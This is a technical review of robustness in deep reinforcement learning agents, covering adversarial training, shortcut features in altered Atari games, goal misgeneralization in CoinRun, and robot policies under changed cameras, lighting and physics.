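Training against tiny attacks could create this weakness. Suppose an object is 100 levels brighter than a dark background. A policy could detect it by subtracting a background pixel from an object pixel, or by reading the object pixel alone. An attacker who can change each pixel by one level can raise one and lower the other, which shifts the difference by 2 but the single reading by only 1. Both methods give the same signal, so a penalty on worst-case changes favours the single reading. If the whole screen then becomes 20 levels brighter, the difference stays the same but the single reading shifts by 20.

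More generally, if the best action's lead has gradient $g$, then near a given frame an attack of size $\epsilon$ can reduce the lead by $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$, while a brightness shift of $\beta$ changes it by $\beta \sum_i g_i$. Adversarial training reduces the first sum. The magnitude of the second sum can't exceed the first, but it can grow even as the first falls if positive and negative entries no longer cancel. Comparing the two sums in standard and adversarially trained agents would test this explanation.

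The formula also suggests training with a larger $\epsilon$ as a remedy. A shift of 3.1 levels is already about three times the 1/255 radius typical of these methods. Wu and Vorobeychik's Pong agents, which withstood attacks of up to 25/255, would probably withstand a brightness shift of 20 levels, but not necessarily a tilt.

In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Is Neither Robust nor Safe*, Korkmaz (2024) concludes that standard policies are in general more robust under natural change than adversarially trained ones. The brightness tests support this only for changes in brightness and for agents trained with a small radius. Blur in BankHeist is a clear counterexample.

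### Concentrated and uneven sensitivity

In the 2024 paper that introduced RA-NLD, Korkmaz also used the method on ordinary frames to test agents trained with the penalty. These agents' principal sensitive directions were much more tightly concentrated than those of standard agents and lay in different parts of the screen. This agrees with the 2021 pixel maps and means that the training moved the most sensitive areas rather than removing all sensitivity.

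A pattern confined to a few pixels fits less well with a simple shift to low frequencies, because its energy is spread over all frequencies. Korkmaz did find that the Fourier transforms of these directions were more evenly spread after adversarial training. The two results are compatible, since the 2021 paper analysed the smallest successful attacks and the 2024 paper analysed average gradients. But together they suggest that "more sensitive to low frequencies" describes these policies incompletely.

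Korkmaz then recorded the squared length of the loss gradient at each frame. In RoadRunner and Freeway, the adversarially trained agent's values varied much more over time than the standard agent's and had sharp peaks. Korkmaz interprets the peaks as extreme instability.

However, the peaks could partly reflect the scale of the action values. The loss gradient is much larger in frames where two actions are nearly tied than in frames with a clear best action, and larger action values widen this difference. For example, the gradient is about 100 times larger when the best action leads by 0.1 than when it leads by 3. Doubling every action value raises that ratio to about 33,000 without changing any decision. An agent with larger action values would therefore look less stable by this measure even if it made the same decisions on every possible frame. Korkmaz later found that adversarially trained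 agents have larger action values. Adjusting the softmax temperature to the scale of each agent's values would make the comparison fairer.

The feature correlation quotients for natural changes come only from standard agents, so it is unknown whether tilting the screen moves an adversarially trained agent's sensitive direction more or less than it moves a standard agent's.

### How the penalty can distort action values

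In the 2026 paper *How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning*, Korkmaz looks for a cause in the training method. "Counterfactual" here refers to the values of actions that the agent doesn't take. The method's penalty is lower when the best action's value is far above the others, whether or not any of the values are correct. Korkmaz proves that the combined training loss can therefore be lower for wrong values than for the true ones.

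The proof uses a decision process with two states and three actions, in which every action leads to the other state. The table gives example numbers for state 1 that meet the proof's conditions, with a discount factor of 0.9. State 2 is the same except that actions 1 and 2 swap roles.

| Action in state 1 | Reward | True value | Distorted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.100 |
| 2 | −0.81 | 0.09 | 0.099 |
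| 3 | −0.80 | 0.10 | 0.090 |

Each action value is a weighted sum of the state's features, and the true weight vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The distortion multiplies the weights of actions 1 and 2 by 1.1 and those of action 3 by 0.9. In state 1, action 1 still ranks first, but its value is now too high, and actions 2 and 3 have swapped ranks.

Let the attacker move the features by a length of up to 0.1. With the true values, the strongest rival in state 1 is action 3, and the penalty is

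$$0.10 - 1.00 + 0.1\sqrt{2} = -0.759.$$

With the distorted values, the strongest rival is action 2:

$$0.099 - 1.100 + 0.1 \times 1.1\sqrt{2} = -0.845.$$

Over both states, the distortion lowers the penalty by 0.174 but raises the ordinary training loss, the average squared error in the Bellman equation, from 0 to only 0.0056. The total of loss and penalty is lower, so minimising it favours the distorted values over the true ones.

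The actions change order because the penalty applies only to the strongest competing action. It pushes action 3, the true second-best, down until it ranks below action 2.

This example depends on the proof leaving out the margin $c$ in Zhang and colleagues' penalty, which stops the penalty from falling below $-c$. With a margin of 0.5, the penalty would be −0.5 per state for both sets of values, and the true values would have the lower total loss. The margin doesn't remove the problem in general, because the penalty still acts wherever the best action's true lead is small. Atari games have many such frames, including those in Pong where the ball is moving away. But the theorem as proved applies to a penalty without this lower limit, and it shows that wrong values with a lower loss exist without showing that training will find them.

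Another theorem in the paper concerns overestimation. Its example has two states at a distance of 1. The true values of the two actions are 0.01 and 0 in the first state, and 0.8 and 1.0 in the second. If the values are linear in the state's features, the two actions become equal in value about 5% of the way from the first state to the second, so a perturbation of length 0.1 can change the decision. Korkmaz makes the decision robust by raising the first state's values to 0.8 and 0.7, which overestimates the best action's value by a factor of 80. But lowering the second action's value to −0.09 and leaving the best action's at its correct 0.01 would create the same gap of 0.1 and make the decision equally robust. The example shows that robust linear values sometimes have to be inaccurate, but not that they have to be too high.

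### Forcing the agent's second choice

Korkmaz tested how well the learned values rank actions by overriding the agent's choices. In one test, the agent had to take its second-ranked action in a randomly chosen fraction of frames. In a separate test, it had to take its last-ranked action instead. If the ranking is good, taking the second-ranked action should lower the score much less than taking the last-ranked one. The table gives the average share of the score lost as the fraction rises from 0 to 1, for standard agents and agents trained with the penalty.

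| Game | Second choice: standard | Second choice: adversarial | Last choice: standard | Last choice: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.191 | 0.449 | 0.398 | 0.311 |
| RoadRunner | 0.247 | 0.414 | 0.393 | 0.345 |
| Freeway | 0.302 | 0.351 | 0.311 | 0.241 |

In all three games, the adversarially trained agents lost more performance when made to take their second-ranked action than when made to take their lowest-ranked one. Korkmaz says that these agents assign random values to the actions they don't take. But random values would make the two losses about equal, so the ranking seems to be partly reversed. A penalty that lowers the value of the best alternative action would be expected to have roughly this effect. The standard agent ranks its actions sensibly in BankHeist and RoadRunner, but in Freeway the difference between the two losses (0.302 and 0.311) is within the margins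 of error.

The problem appears with more than one training method. Korkmaz found a similar pattern with the method of Li, Zhang and colleagues that gives more weight to large errors. Korkmaz's *Supplementary Material of How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning* reports that in RoadRunner, taking the second-choice action reduced the RADIAL agent's performance far more than the standard agent's, while taking the last-choice action reduced it less than the standard agent's.

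The adversarially trained agents also had higher action values than standard agents with similar scores. This suggests overestimation, although the standard agents' values could also be too low. Comparing each agent's values with the discounted rewards it later collected would show which is true.

None of these experiments changes the picture on the screen, but they show that some adversarially trained agents are bad at ranking the actions they normally don't take. This could matter under natural change. If a tilted screen makes an agent miss its first choice, it will lose more if its second choice is harmful. But adversarially trained agents may make fewer mistakes, and the total loss depends on both the number of mistakes and the loss from each. In BankHeist, for example, an agent trained with the penalty lost almost nothing under blur in the 2023 tests, even though agents trained with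 such a penalty had badly ordered values in the 2026 tests. Recording how often natural changes alter each agent's action, and how much each altered action lowers the score, would show how well the theory explains the scores.

### Weaker adversaries as a remedy

Two other papers from 2026 attribute the losses from adversarial training to fixable flaws in the training method. Li, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, start from the earlier result that the same policy can be best both with and without an attacker, provided that perturbations don't change which action is best. They argue that training against the strongest adversary gets stuck before reaching this policy.

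An attack never raises a policy's expected return, and it greatly lowers the return of a fragile policy. Adversarial training raises the return under attack in small steps, so it can't pass through fragile policies to reach a policy with a higher return. In an example with two states and two actions, training from about a third of the starting policies ended at a robust policy with a low return.

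The paper's method, BARPO, uses an adversary that chooses the perturbation that changes the policy's action probabilities the most, rather than the one that lowers the return the most. BARPO also mixes in some ordinary training. The table compares BARPO with standard training and with training against the strongest adversary on four simulated walking robots. The first number is the return without an attack, and the second is the lowest average return under any of six attacks.

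| Robot | Standard | Strongest adversary | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

BARPO recovers nearly all of the ordinary return, or exceeds it, and also withstands attacks better. The ordinary training in the mixture could explain much of the recovery. When Li and colleagues added ordinary training to training against the strongest adversary, returns without an attack were between 3,699 and 5,390, close to BARPO's. The new adversary made more difference under attack, for example raising the lowest return in HalfCheetah from 1,086 to 3,181.

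These results weaken the claim that robustness to attacks must reduce ordinary performance. They provide little evidence about natural change, because five of the six attacks use information from trained networks and the sixth is random noise. Noise is a poor test because it reduced the standard agents' return by at most about 12%. A constant error in one joint sensor would be closer to Korkmaz's brightness shift, since it would push every observation in the same direction. The agents learn action probabilities instead of choosing the action with the highest $Q$, so Korkmaz's results on badly ordered action values don't directly apply to them.

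In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) blame attacks of a fixed strength. An agent crossing a narrow bridge may have no way to recover from a perturbation that would be harmless in an open field. An attack that is too strong at the bridge stops the agent from ever getting across, so it has nothing to learn from, but one that is weak everywhere teaches it little about robustness.

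Their solution is to limit the attack at each state by what a well-adapted agent could still achieve. If $Q_{\text{clean}}$ is the best achievable value without an attack and $Q_{\text{worst}}$ is the best achievable value under the strongest permitted one, the attack must leave at least

$$Q_{\text{worst}} + \alpha\,(Q_{\text{clean}} - Q_{\text{worst}})$$

within reach. With values of 100 and 20 and $\alpha = 0.6$, for instance, the agent must still be able to earn 68. In practice, nobody knows these best values, so a second network estimates the return of a slowly updated copy of the agent at different attack strengths. The method finds the largest strength that meets the condition and draws the actual strength at random from a distribution based on it.

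Schott and colleagues fine-tuned a trained HalfCheetah agent in this way. The version with $\alpha = 0.6$ did better than agents trained with fixed or uniformly random strengths, both with and without an attack. An agent trained at one fixed strength did well at that strength but not at much smaller or larger ones.

The weakness at smaller strengths matters for natural change because an agent that survives a strong attack may still cope poorly with a mild disturbance. A guarantee that covers every perturbation up to some size would include the smaller ones, but the attacks in this experiment always have the full length, so the agent gets no practice with anything milder. Training on a range of strengths fixes this, although every perturbation still points in a direction computed from the agent's own networks.

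Schott and colleagues suggest that their method could help agents transfer to new environments, but they tested only attacks on observations and left altered dynamics to future work. HalfCheetah's observations are body positions and speeds, not images, and no one has tested whether either remedy would protect an Atari agent from a slightly brighter screen.

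## What policies rely on when objects or rules change

A Pong agent that is sensitive to the pixels of both the ball and the opponent's paddle could be using either one to decide where to move. Small perturbations can't show which, because moving an object across the screen changes its pixels by their full contrast. Changing the game so that the positions of the ball and the paddle imply different moves can show which one the agent uses.

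### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, the computer opponent's paddle follows the height of the ball with a short delay. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, recorded both heights every ten frames over 100,000 frames of random play and found a correlation of 99.6%. An agent can therefore position its paddle almost as well by watching the opponent's paddle as by watching the ball. The opponent's paddle may be easier to follow, because the ball flickers on the screen.

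They noticed this because they had built an agent whose decisions a person can read. The agent starts from a list of objects and their properties, such as position, which in these experiments came from the emulator's memory. It computes relations between objects, such as the vertical distance between two objects, and a decision tree uses these relations to choose an action. In Pong, the tree based its moves on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

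Delfosse and colleagues then hid the opponent from the screen, though it kept playing. Both the readable agents and ordinary image-based agents, which normally scored 16 to 17, dropped to the level of random play. Importance maps had not revealed this weakness, since they highlighted the ball and both paddles.

An agent can play Pong well using only the ball and its own paddle. Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the inputs of a readable agent and retrained it. The retrained agent scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong and could also play with the opponent hidden. The original agents' failure when the opponent is hidden therefore comes from what they learned, not from a lack of information needed to play.

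However, an agent doesn't have to ignore the ball completely to fail in this way. Suppose it moves its paddle to the height

$$h = (1-w)\,b + w\,p,$$

where $b$ is the height of the ball, $p$ is the height of the opponent's paddle, and $w$ is the weight on the opponent. While $p$ and $b$ are nearly equal, every value of $w$ works about equally well. If the opponent stops 50 pixels away from the ball's height, the agent misplaces its paddle by $50w$ pixels. The paddle is 16 pixels tall, so the agent misses once $w$ exceeds about 0.16. An agent that takes most of its information from the ball can still lose nearly every point.

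### Overfitting to the scoreboard

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, had already described this kind of ambiguity in general terms. They write what the agent sees in level $\theta$ as

$$\phi_\theta(s) = h\big(f(s),\, g_\theta(s)\big).$$

Here $f$ produces the features that mean the same thing in every level, such as the player and the monsters, $g_\theta$ produces features that vary between levels, such as the background, and $h$ combines them into one observation. Within a single level, each part may reveal enough about the state to choose the right action. In a linear control problem, a policy trained on one level can base any share of its decision on $f$ and the rest on $g_\theta$ and perform equally well on that level, just as any $w$ works in ordinary Pong. Song and colleagues prove that, in a one-step version of this problem,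 gradient descent from a random start doesn't remove the part of the policy that depends on $g_\theta$, so the policy does worse on new levels.

One practical example is Sonic the Hedgehog, where the agent earns reward for moving right. It trained on 47 levels and was tested on 11 new ones. Importance maps highlighted the timer, the scoreboard, and clouds that drift backwards as Sonic runs forwards. An agent that saw only the scoreboard reached the same training reward as one that saw the whole screen.

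When Song and colleagues blacked out the scoreboard during training, the average reward on new levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one type of network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. Separate training runs typically differed by about 40, so the improvement is probably real. It is also small, which suggests the scoreboard was only one of several misleading cues.

### Altered Atari games

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*, extended these tests to 16 Atari games with 50 variations. They overwrite values in the emulator's memory while the game runs to recolour, move, freeze or remove objects. In their "lazy enemy" version of Pong, the opponent stands still after returning the ball and moves again once the agent has hit the ball back. The ball flies towards the agent just as it does in the original game.

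They trained agents with PPO on the original games and tested them on the variations. They also trained new agents directly on each variation, which shows whether this kind of agent can learn it at all. At least three people played each game.

| Change | PPO, original game | Same agent, changed game | PPO trained on changed game | People, original and changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: lazy enemy | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 / −12.2 |
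| Boxing: player has one working arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 / −12.8 |
| Freeway: all cars the same colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 / 29.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 / 6,149 |
| Space Invaders: no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 640 / 726 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 / 12,200 |
| Donkey Kong: no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 / 50,000 |

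The clearest result is in Pong. The version with a lazy enemy is no harder for PPO to learn than the original, yet an agent trained on the original loses badly when it plays this version. Every object looks the same in both versions, so unfamiliar visuals can't easily explain the failure.

The results for Kangaroo and Donkey Kong look worse, but they are weaker evidence that agents relied on the wrong object. Agents trained on the changed games also scored 0, so those games seem to be hard for PPO to learn. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to a captive joey, but Delfosse and colleagues found that punching monkeys earns about 4.5 times as many points. An agent that learned to punch monkeys learned what the reward favoured, and removing the monkeys removes its source of points. When agents could start on higher floors, closer to the joey, they learned to reach it.

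### Agents and people

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison with six algorithms and 17 games. Most of the agents came from public collections and had trained on 200 million frames. For 15 of the games, people practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and a changed version for another 15. The analysis included 128 of the 160 participants.

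The table gives each score before and after the change. M-DQN is a variant of DQN, and IMPALA learns action probabilities from many copies of the game at once.

| Change | M-DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: lazy enemy | 20 / −16 | 18 / −15 | 9 / 6 | −15.2 / −12.2 |
| Freeway: cars stand still | 34 / 0.4 | 31 / 7.6 | 33 / 35 | 17.7 / 35.8 |
| Boxing: player turns red | 95 / −2 | 99 / −1 | 94 / −3 | −2.8 / −0.9 |
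| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 284 / 15 | 391 / 4 | 303 / 76 | 8.4 / 10.3 |
| Space Invaders: shields move three pixels | 6,183 / 820 | 1,406 / 1,158 | 11,514 / 8,252 | 238 / 287 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 3,961 / 1,412 | 7,225 / 357 | 3,652 / 631 | 997 / 674 |

People did better on the changed version in 13 of the 15 games, while most agents did much worse. Even IMPALA, the least affected agent, lost more than half its performance in ten games. The failures in Freeway are especially odd because stationary cars should be easy to avoid. Perhaps the agents had learned to wait for a car to pass, which no longer works.

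The comparison with people needs care because most participants were beginners. In Pong, their average score rose by only three points in the changed game, and the confidence intervals overlap. Blüml and colleagues measure change relative to random play, which scores −20.6 in both versions. By that measure, people improved by 55%, from 5.4 to 8.4 points above random, while the PPO agent's performance fell by 85%. But the PPO agent still scored 5.6 points above random, about as well as people did in the original game. The study shows that people's skills carried over better, but it doesn't show that people play the changed game much better than the failed agents.

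Some changes also take away rewards, as in Kangaroo. Removing the enemies from Seaquest leaves nothing to shoot, and the PPO and IMPALA agents' scores fell to 0. This study did not train new agents on the changed games, so its results can't distinguish agents that relied on the wrong object from agents that had learned only one way to score.

Colour changes avoid this problem because they don't change the rules. Most of these agents see frames in greyscale, so they see a new colour only as a different shade of grey. Recolouring River Raid cut the PPO agent's score from 16,186 to 368, well below the 1,476 scored by random play. The score of an agent trained on images of the objects with the background blanked out dropped only from 7,948 to 7,638.

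Turning all of Breakout's bricks red had no clear effect on the DQN agent (123 before, 144 after), but Beylier and colleagues found that recolouring the bricks almost completely ruined their DQN agents' play. The recoloured bricks may have been different shades of grey in the two studies, or the two sets of agents may have learned to use different features.

The algorithms also differ in how they respond to small movements of an object. Moving the shields in Space Invaders by one pixel lowered the DQN agent's score from 4,173 to 1,314, but PPO and IMPALA scored about the same as before. Blüml and colleagues suggest that a network's design matters more than the algorithm, since IMPALA used a larger network. However, they report in their appendix that the PPO agents had the same kind of image-processing layers as IMPALA. If so, network design can't easily explain why IMPALA did so much better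 than PPO.

### The coin experiment

The Pong agent's mistake makes it look incompetent, but an agent can also keep its skills and use them to reach the wrong place. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this with CoinRun, a platform game that generates new levels automatically. The agent starts on the left and avoids enemies and obstacles, and its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level in training, but was at a random reachable place in testing.

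The trained agent generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. It still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, so it had lost little of its ability to get through a level. Going right had always earned the same reward as going to the coin, and the agent had learned to go right.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. It occurs when a policy gets little reward in a changed environment but still acts as though it were competently pursuing some other reward. Their formal definition compares two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the sequence of states and actions that the policy produces:

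$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

The first is the probability that an agent pursuing some reward function $R$ would produce $\tau$, averaged over possible reward functions. The second is the same probability for policies $d$ that nobody optimised for any reward. The weights $\eta$ express how plausible each reward or policy is beforehand. A policy with a low reward misgeneralises its goal if the first probability is higher on average. Whether a policy meets this definition therefore depends on the weights. Langosco and colleagues calculated both probabilities explicitly only in a small grid world. In CoinRun they used a simpler test and counted how often the agent died or got stuck and how often it reached the end but missed the coin.

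A score alone would not show this distinction. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the agent collected the moved coin in 59.1% of levels. A baseline agent collected it in 55.5%, because the coin is often in the way, so the trained agent had hardly been aiming for it. But if the trained agent had collected nearly every coin in training, the impact by Korkmaz's measure would be about 0.4, which would suggest a moderate loss of skill.

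Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. This makes sense if the agent only slightly favors one of the two goals, since a few counterexamples can then change which one it pursues.

The ambiguity can also be between two properties of the same object. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had mostly learned the colour. Neither choice is clearly wrong, because the training reward never distinguished colour from shape.

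The failure in lazy-enemy Pong could be of either kind. If the agent's paddle stays level with the motionless opponent, the agent is still following something competently. If the paddle moves erratically, the unfamiliar combination of positions has disrupted its skill. Recording the heights of both paddles, rather than only the scores, would distinguish the two cases.

### Robot policies under changed cameras, lighting and layouts

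*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tests robot policies in a similar way, by changing a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles objects according to written instructions. The benchmark has 10,030 variants covering seven kinds of change, according to *DIVA* (2026), which also used it. Camera variants change the position, angle or field of view; lighting variants change the brightness, direction, colour or shadows; and layout variants add distracting objects or move the target.

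The policies in the table learned by imitation, copying recorded demonstrations instead of learning from rewards. Under the benchmark's standard protocol, their training included none of the changes. The figures are percentages of tasks completed.

| Policy | Camera | Lighting | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.8 | 8.1 | 28.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 56.4 | 88.7 | 74.2 |
| w²VLA | 9.8 | 87.0 | 67.3 |
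| MCF-Proto | 69.7 | 98.3 | 82.1 |
| ΔWAM | 60.9 | 86.8 | 58.4 |

The first two rows come from *LIBERO-Plus*, and the others from *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) and *ΔWAM* (2026). *ΔWAM* also reports an overall success rate of 87.8%, but that can't be right if it used the standard numbers of variants. Given its results for six of the seven kinds of change, the overall rate would be at most 83.4%, even with perfect success on the seventh.

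Newer policies handle lighting changes well but still struggle when the camera moves. The policy w²VLA loses 1.6 percentage points under changed lighting and 78.8 when the camera moves. This is probably because the camera never moved in the demonstrations, so a cup at a given spot in the image always required the same arm movement. A policy could learn which movement goes with each spot in the image without learning where the cup is relative to the arm. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* describes movements in a coordinate frame that depends on what the robot sees, instead of a fixed one, and reports its largest gains when the camera or the robot's starting pose changes.

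Moving the target object is the closest parallel to moving the coin, since a policy may have memorised where to reach. But the layout figures combine moved targets with added distractions, so they don't show how often policies rely on a memorised location. The different kinds of change also aren't matched in size, and milder camera movements would probably give higher scores.

These results don't show whether robot policies trained by reinforcement learning would do better than those trained on demonstrations. The Atari and CoinRun agents learned by reinforcement, but their tasks are too different for a fair comparison. Trial and error might help somewhat, because a robot that explores encounters more positions than a demonstrator would show it. But neither method can teach a policy to ignore a cue that is reliable in every training episode, such as the position of a fixed camera.

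### What reliance on objects implies for the three views

Training against small worst-case perturbations is unlikely to remove the Pong shortcut. A policy that relies on the opponent's paddle could still make the same decision under every change of 1/255 per pixel, because changes that small can't make the paddle appear to be somewhere else. Training against $\ell_2$ attacks might even encourage the shortcut. Erasing an object that covers $k$ pixels with contrast $c$ takes a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm of $c\sqrt{k}$. If the paddle covers eight times as many pixels as the ball, at equal contrast, erasing it takes a perturbation with a norm about 2.8 times as large, which makes the paddle the safer cue. Under the $\ell_\infty$ limits more common in work on Atari, a larger object is no harder to erase.

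A different set of perturbations could work. If the adversary could draw the opponent's paddle at any height while the ball approaches, the policy would have to use the ball. Redrawing the paddle would not change the best action, so resisting this adversary need not reduce the ordinary score. Agents trained against the lazy enemy succeeded, as did agents trained with a few moved coins, which suggests that this kind of training is practical. But someone first has to suspect which object the policy wrongly relies on, and the Pong shortcut went unnoticed for years even though Pong is one of the most heavily studied games in the field.

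Whether the theory of non-robust features explains the Pong failure depends on which perturbations $\Delta$ includes. If $\Delta$ contains only small pixel changes, the opponent's paddle is a robust feature, and the theory doesn't explain the failure. If $\Delta$ includes moving the paddle, the same feature is non-robust. The broader idea, that training rewards any pattern that predicts success, fits Pong, Sonic and CoinRun well. But these cases don't support the claim that the same fragile patterns also cause failures under small attacks.

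The best support for the view that natural change is a separate weakness is that a policy can withstand small attacks and still rely on the wrong object. Korkmaz describes a somewhat different weakness, in which a changed image makes the policy sensitive to new directions. The lazy enemy can defeat an agent whose sensitivities stay the same, because the agent keeps responding to the opponent's position when that position is no longer informative.

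The shortcut might also explain part of the failure on a tilted screen. Rotating an 84-pixel frame by 3 degrees shifts the two paddles vertically by three or four pixels relative to each other. The agent's paddle extends about three pixels above and below its centre, so an agent that lines it up with the opponent's would often miss. The shortcut can't be the whole explanation, because the Pong agent that Sun and colleagues tested also failed after a 1-degree rotation, which misaligns the paddles by little more than a pixel, and after a one-pixel shift, which doesn't misalign them at all. Tilting the screen for an agent trained against the lazy enemy would show how much the shortcut contributes.

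## Changes in dynamics and changes over time

Korkmaz's Atari comparisons each apply one fixed change to the image for a whole run, and they test a policy that has stopped learning. By contrast, when a robot picks up a heavy load, its sensors work as before, but its body responds differently to the same action. Other changes continue while a policy is in use, as when a sensor drifts from day to day.

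### Which part changes, and when

The five components that Wibowo and colleagues list cover all these cases. Each is one factor in the joint probability of a single step:

$$p(s,o,a,s',r) = p(s)\; p(o \mid s)\; \pi(a \mid s,o)\; p(s' \mid s,a)\; p(r \mid s,a,s').$$

The factors represent, in order, the starting state of an episode, the observation, the execution of actions, the dynamics and the reward.

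Wibowo and colleagues distinguish what changes from when it changes. In the out-of-distribution regime, conditions differ between training and testing. In the non-stationary regime, they change while the agent interacts and learns. A combined regime includes both kinds of change. Korkmaz's experiments fall in the out-of-distribution regime and change the agent's observations. The lazy enemy in Pong falls in the same regime but changes the dynamics.

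This scheme classifies a change by its origin, which a policy doesn't observe. Wibowo and colleagues count the colour of a wall as part of the starting state and the settings of a camera as part of the observation. Repainting every object and adjusting the camera could therefore count as different shifts even if they produced identical frames, to which a fixed policy would react identically. The scheme is useful for stating what an experiment tested, but it doesn't predict which features will fail.

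Which fixed policy is more robust can depend on what changes in the environment. Wibowo and colleagues reanalyse RL-ViGen, a benchmark of visual changes, and compare two methods, PIE-G and SGQN, on tasks with a simulated robot hand. When colours changed at the harder setting, PIE-G lost about 30% of its success rate and SGQN about 64%. When the camera moved, PIE-G lost about 81% and SGQN about 43%. These percentages are approximate because Wibowo and colleagues read the training scores off published graphs, but the ranking clearly reverses.

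Robust-Gymnasium, a 2025 benchmark by Gu and colleagues, disturbs different parts of the interaction between agent and environment. A PPO agent controlling the HalfCheetah robot scored 5,751 without disturbance. After training, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its observations reduced the score to 901, while adding it to its actions reduced the score to 3,790. These two disturbances aren't necessarily equally strong, because observations and actions have different units. Agents trained with noisy rewards and tested without noise scored 6,812, more than the original agent.

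### A change in the middle of training

Wibowo and colleagues studied agents that keep learning by training DQN, A2C and PPO agents in a 30-by-30 grid with ten obstacles and one target. Each agent sees only the cells around it. After 250 episodes, the researchers changed one component and continued training for another 150. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes, averaged over five runs. The first row covers the period just before the change, and the other rows cover the last 50 episodes.

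| Component changed | Change | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 96 | 81 | 73 |
| Observation | View offset by one cell along both axes | 61 | 65 | 90 |
| Dynamics | Obstacles move one cell per step | 91 | 44 | 40 |
| Starting state | Agent starts on the right, not at the bottom | 48 | 81 | 62 |
| Carrying out actions | Network outputs rounded | 77 | 78 | 83 |
| Reward | Different rewards for moving, collisions and the target | 68 | 61 | 62 |

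Of the three algorithms, DQN did best and PPO did worst when the obstacles moved, but their rankings reversed when the view shifted. Someone who tested only one of these changes would therefore recommend the algorithm that did worst under the other.

However, the differences between some algorithms are small compared with the variation between runs. PPO was still improving when the change came, so its rise from 73% to 90% doesn't mean that the offset view helped. Averaged over all 400 episodes, every algorithm did worse with any of the five changes than with none.

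The offset view resembles the one-pixel shift that ruined Pong agents' performance. DQN's success rate fell to a low of about 17% before recovering to 61%, so learning repaired some of the damage within 150 episodes. The experiment is much less informative about the immediate effect, which is what the Atari tests measure. Wibowo and colleagues calculate success as a moving average over 50 episodes, so a single episode can't change it by more than 2 percentage points. The largest drop they report as an "immediate shift impact" is 2 points, which is also what a policy that failed completely as soon as the view shifted would produce.

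### Training against forces

The best evidence for worst-case training comes from changes in physics. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots against a second agent that pushes them. In Hopper, for example, the adversary applies forces to the robot's foot. The two agents take turns learning, starting with the robot, and each one's policy stays fixed while the other learns. The adversary's reward is the negative of the robot's.

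The method rests on the idea that an error in the assumed physics acts like an extra force. Suppose motors push a body of mass $m$ upwards with force $F$, and its mass changes to $m'$. If $\ddot x$ is its upward acceleration and $g$ is gravity, Newton's second law gives

$$m'\ddot x = F - m'g \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad m\ddot x = F - mg - (m'-m)(\ddot x + g).$$

The last term is the force that would make the original body move like the heavier one. If the body is 1 kg heavier and isn't accelerating, this is a downward force of about 9.8 newtons. A policy that can handle any push of that size applied at that point has in effect been trained with the extra kilogram, even though the mass never changed.

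A similar argument applies to friction. The friction on a sliding foot is proportional to how hard the foot presses down, so pulling the foot upwards has the same effect as making the ground more slippery. Pinto and colleagues found that Hopper's adversary had learned to reduce friction this way while the robot was on the ground and to push against its motion while it was in the air.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with this adversarial method and 50 with ordinary TRPO, then changed the robots' torso mass and the friction of the ground. The adversarially trained policies generally scored higher under the new conditions, including most combinations of changed mass and friction, though the paper shows these results only as graphs. This robustness didn't require giving up much performance under unchanged physics, where the best adversarially trained policy scored 5,854 in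 Walker2d, against 5,418 for the best ordinary one. In HalfCheetah the scores were 5,444 and 5,093, and in Hopper they were almost equal (3,590 and 3,614).

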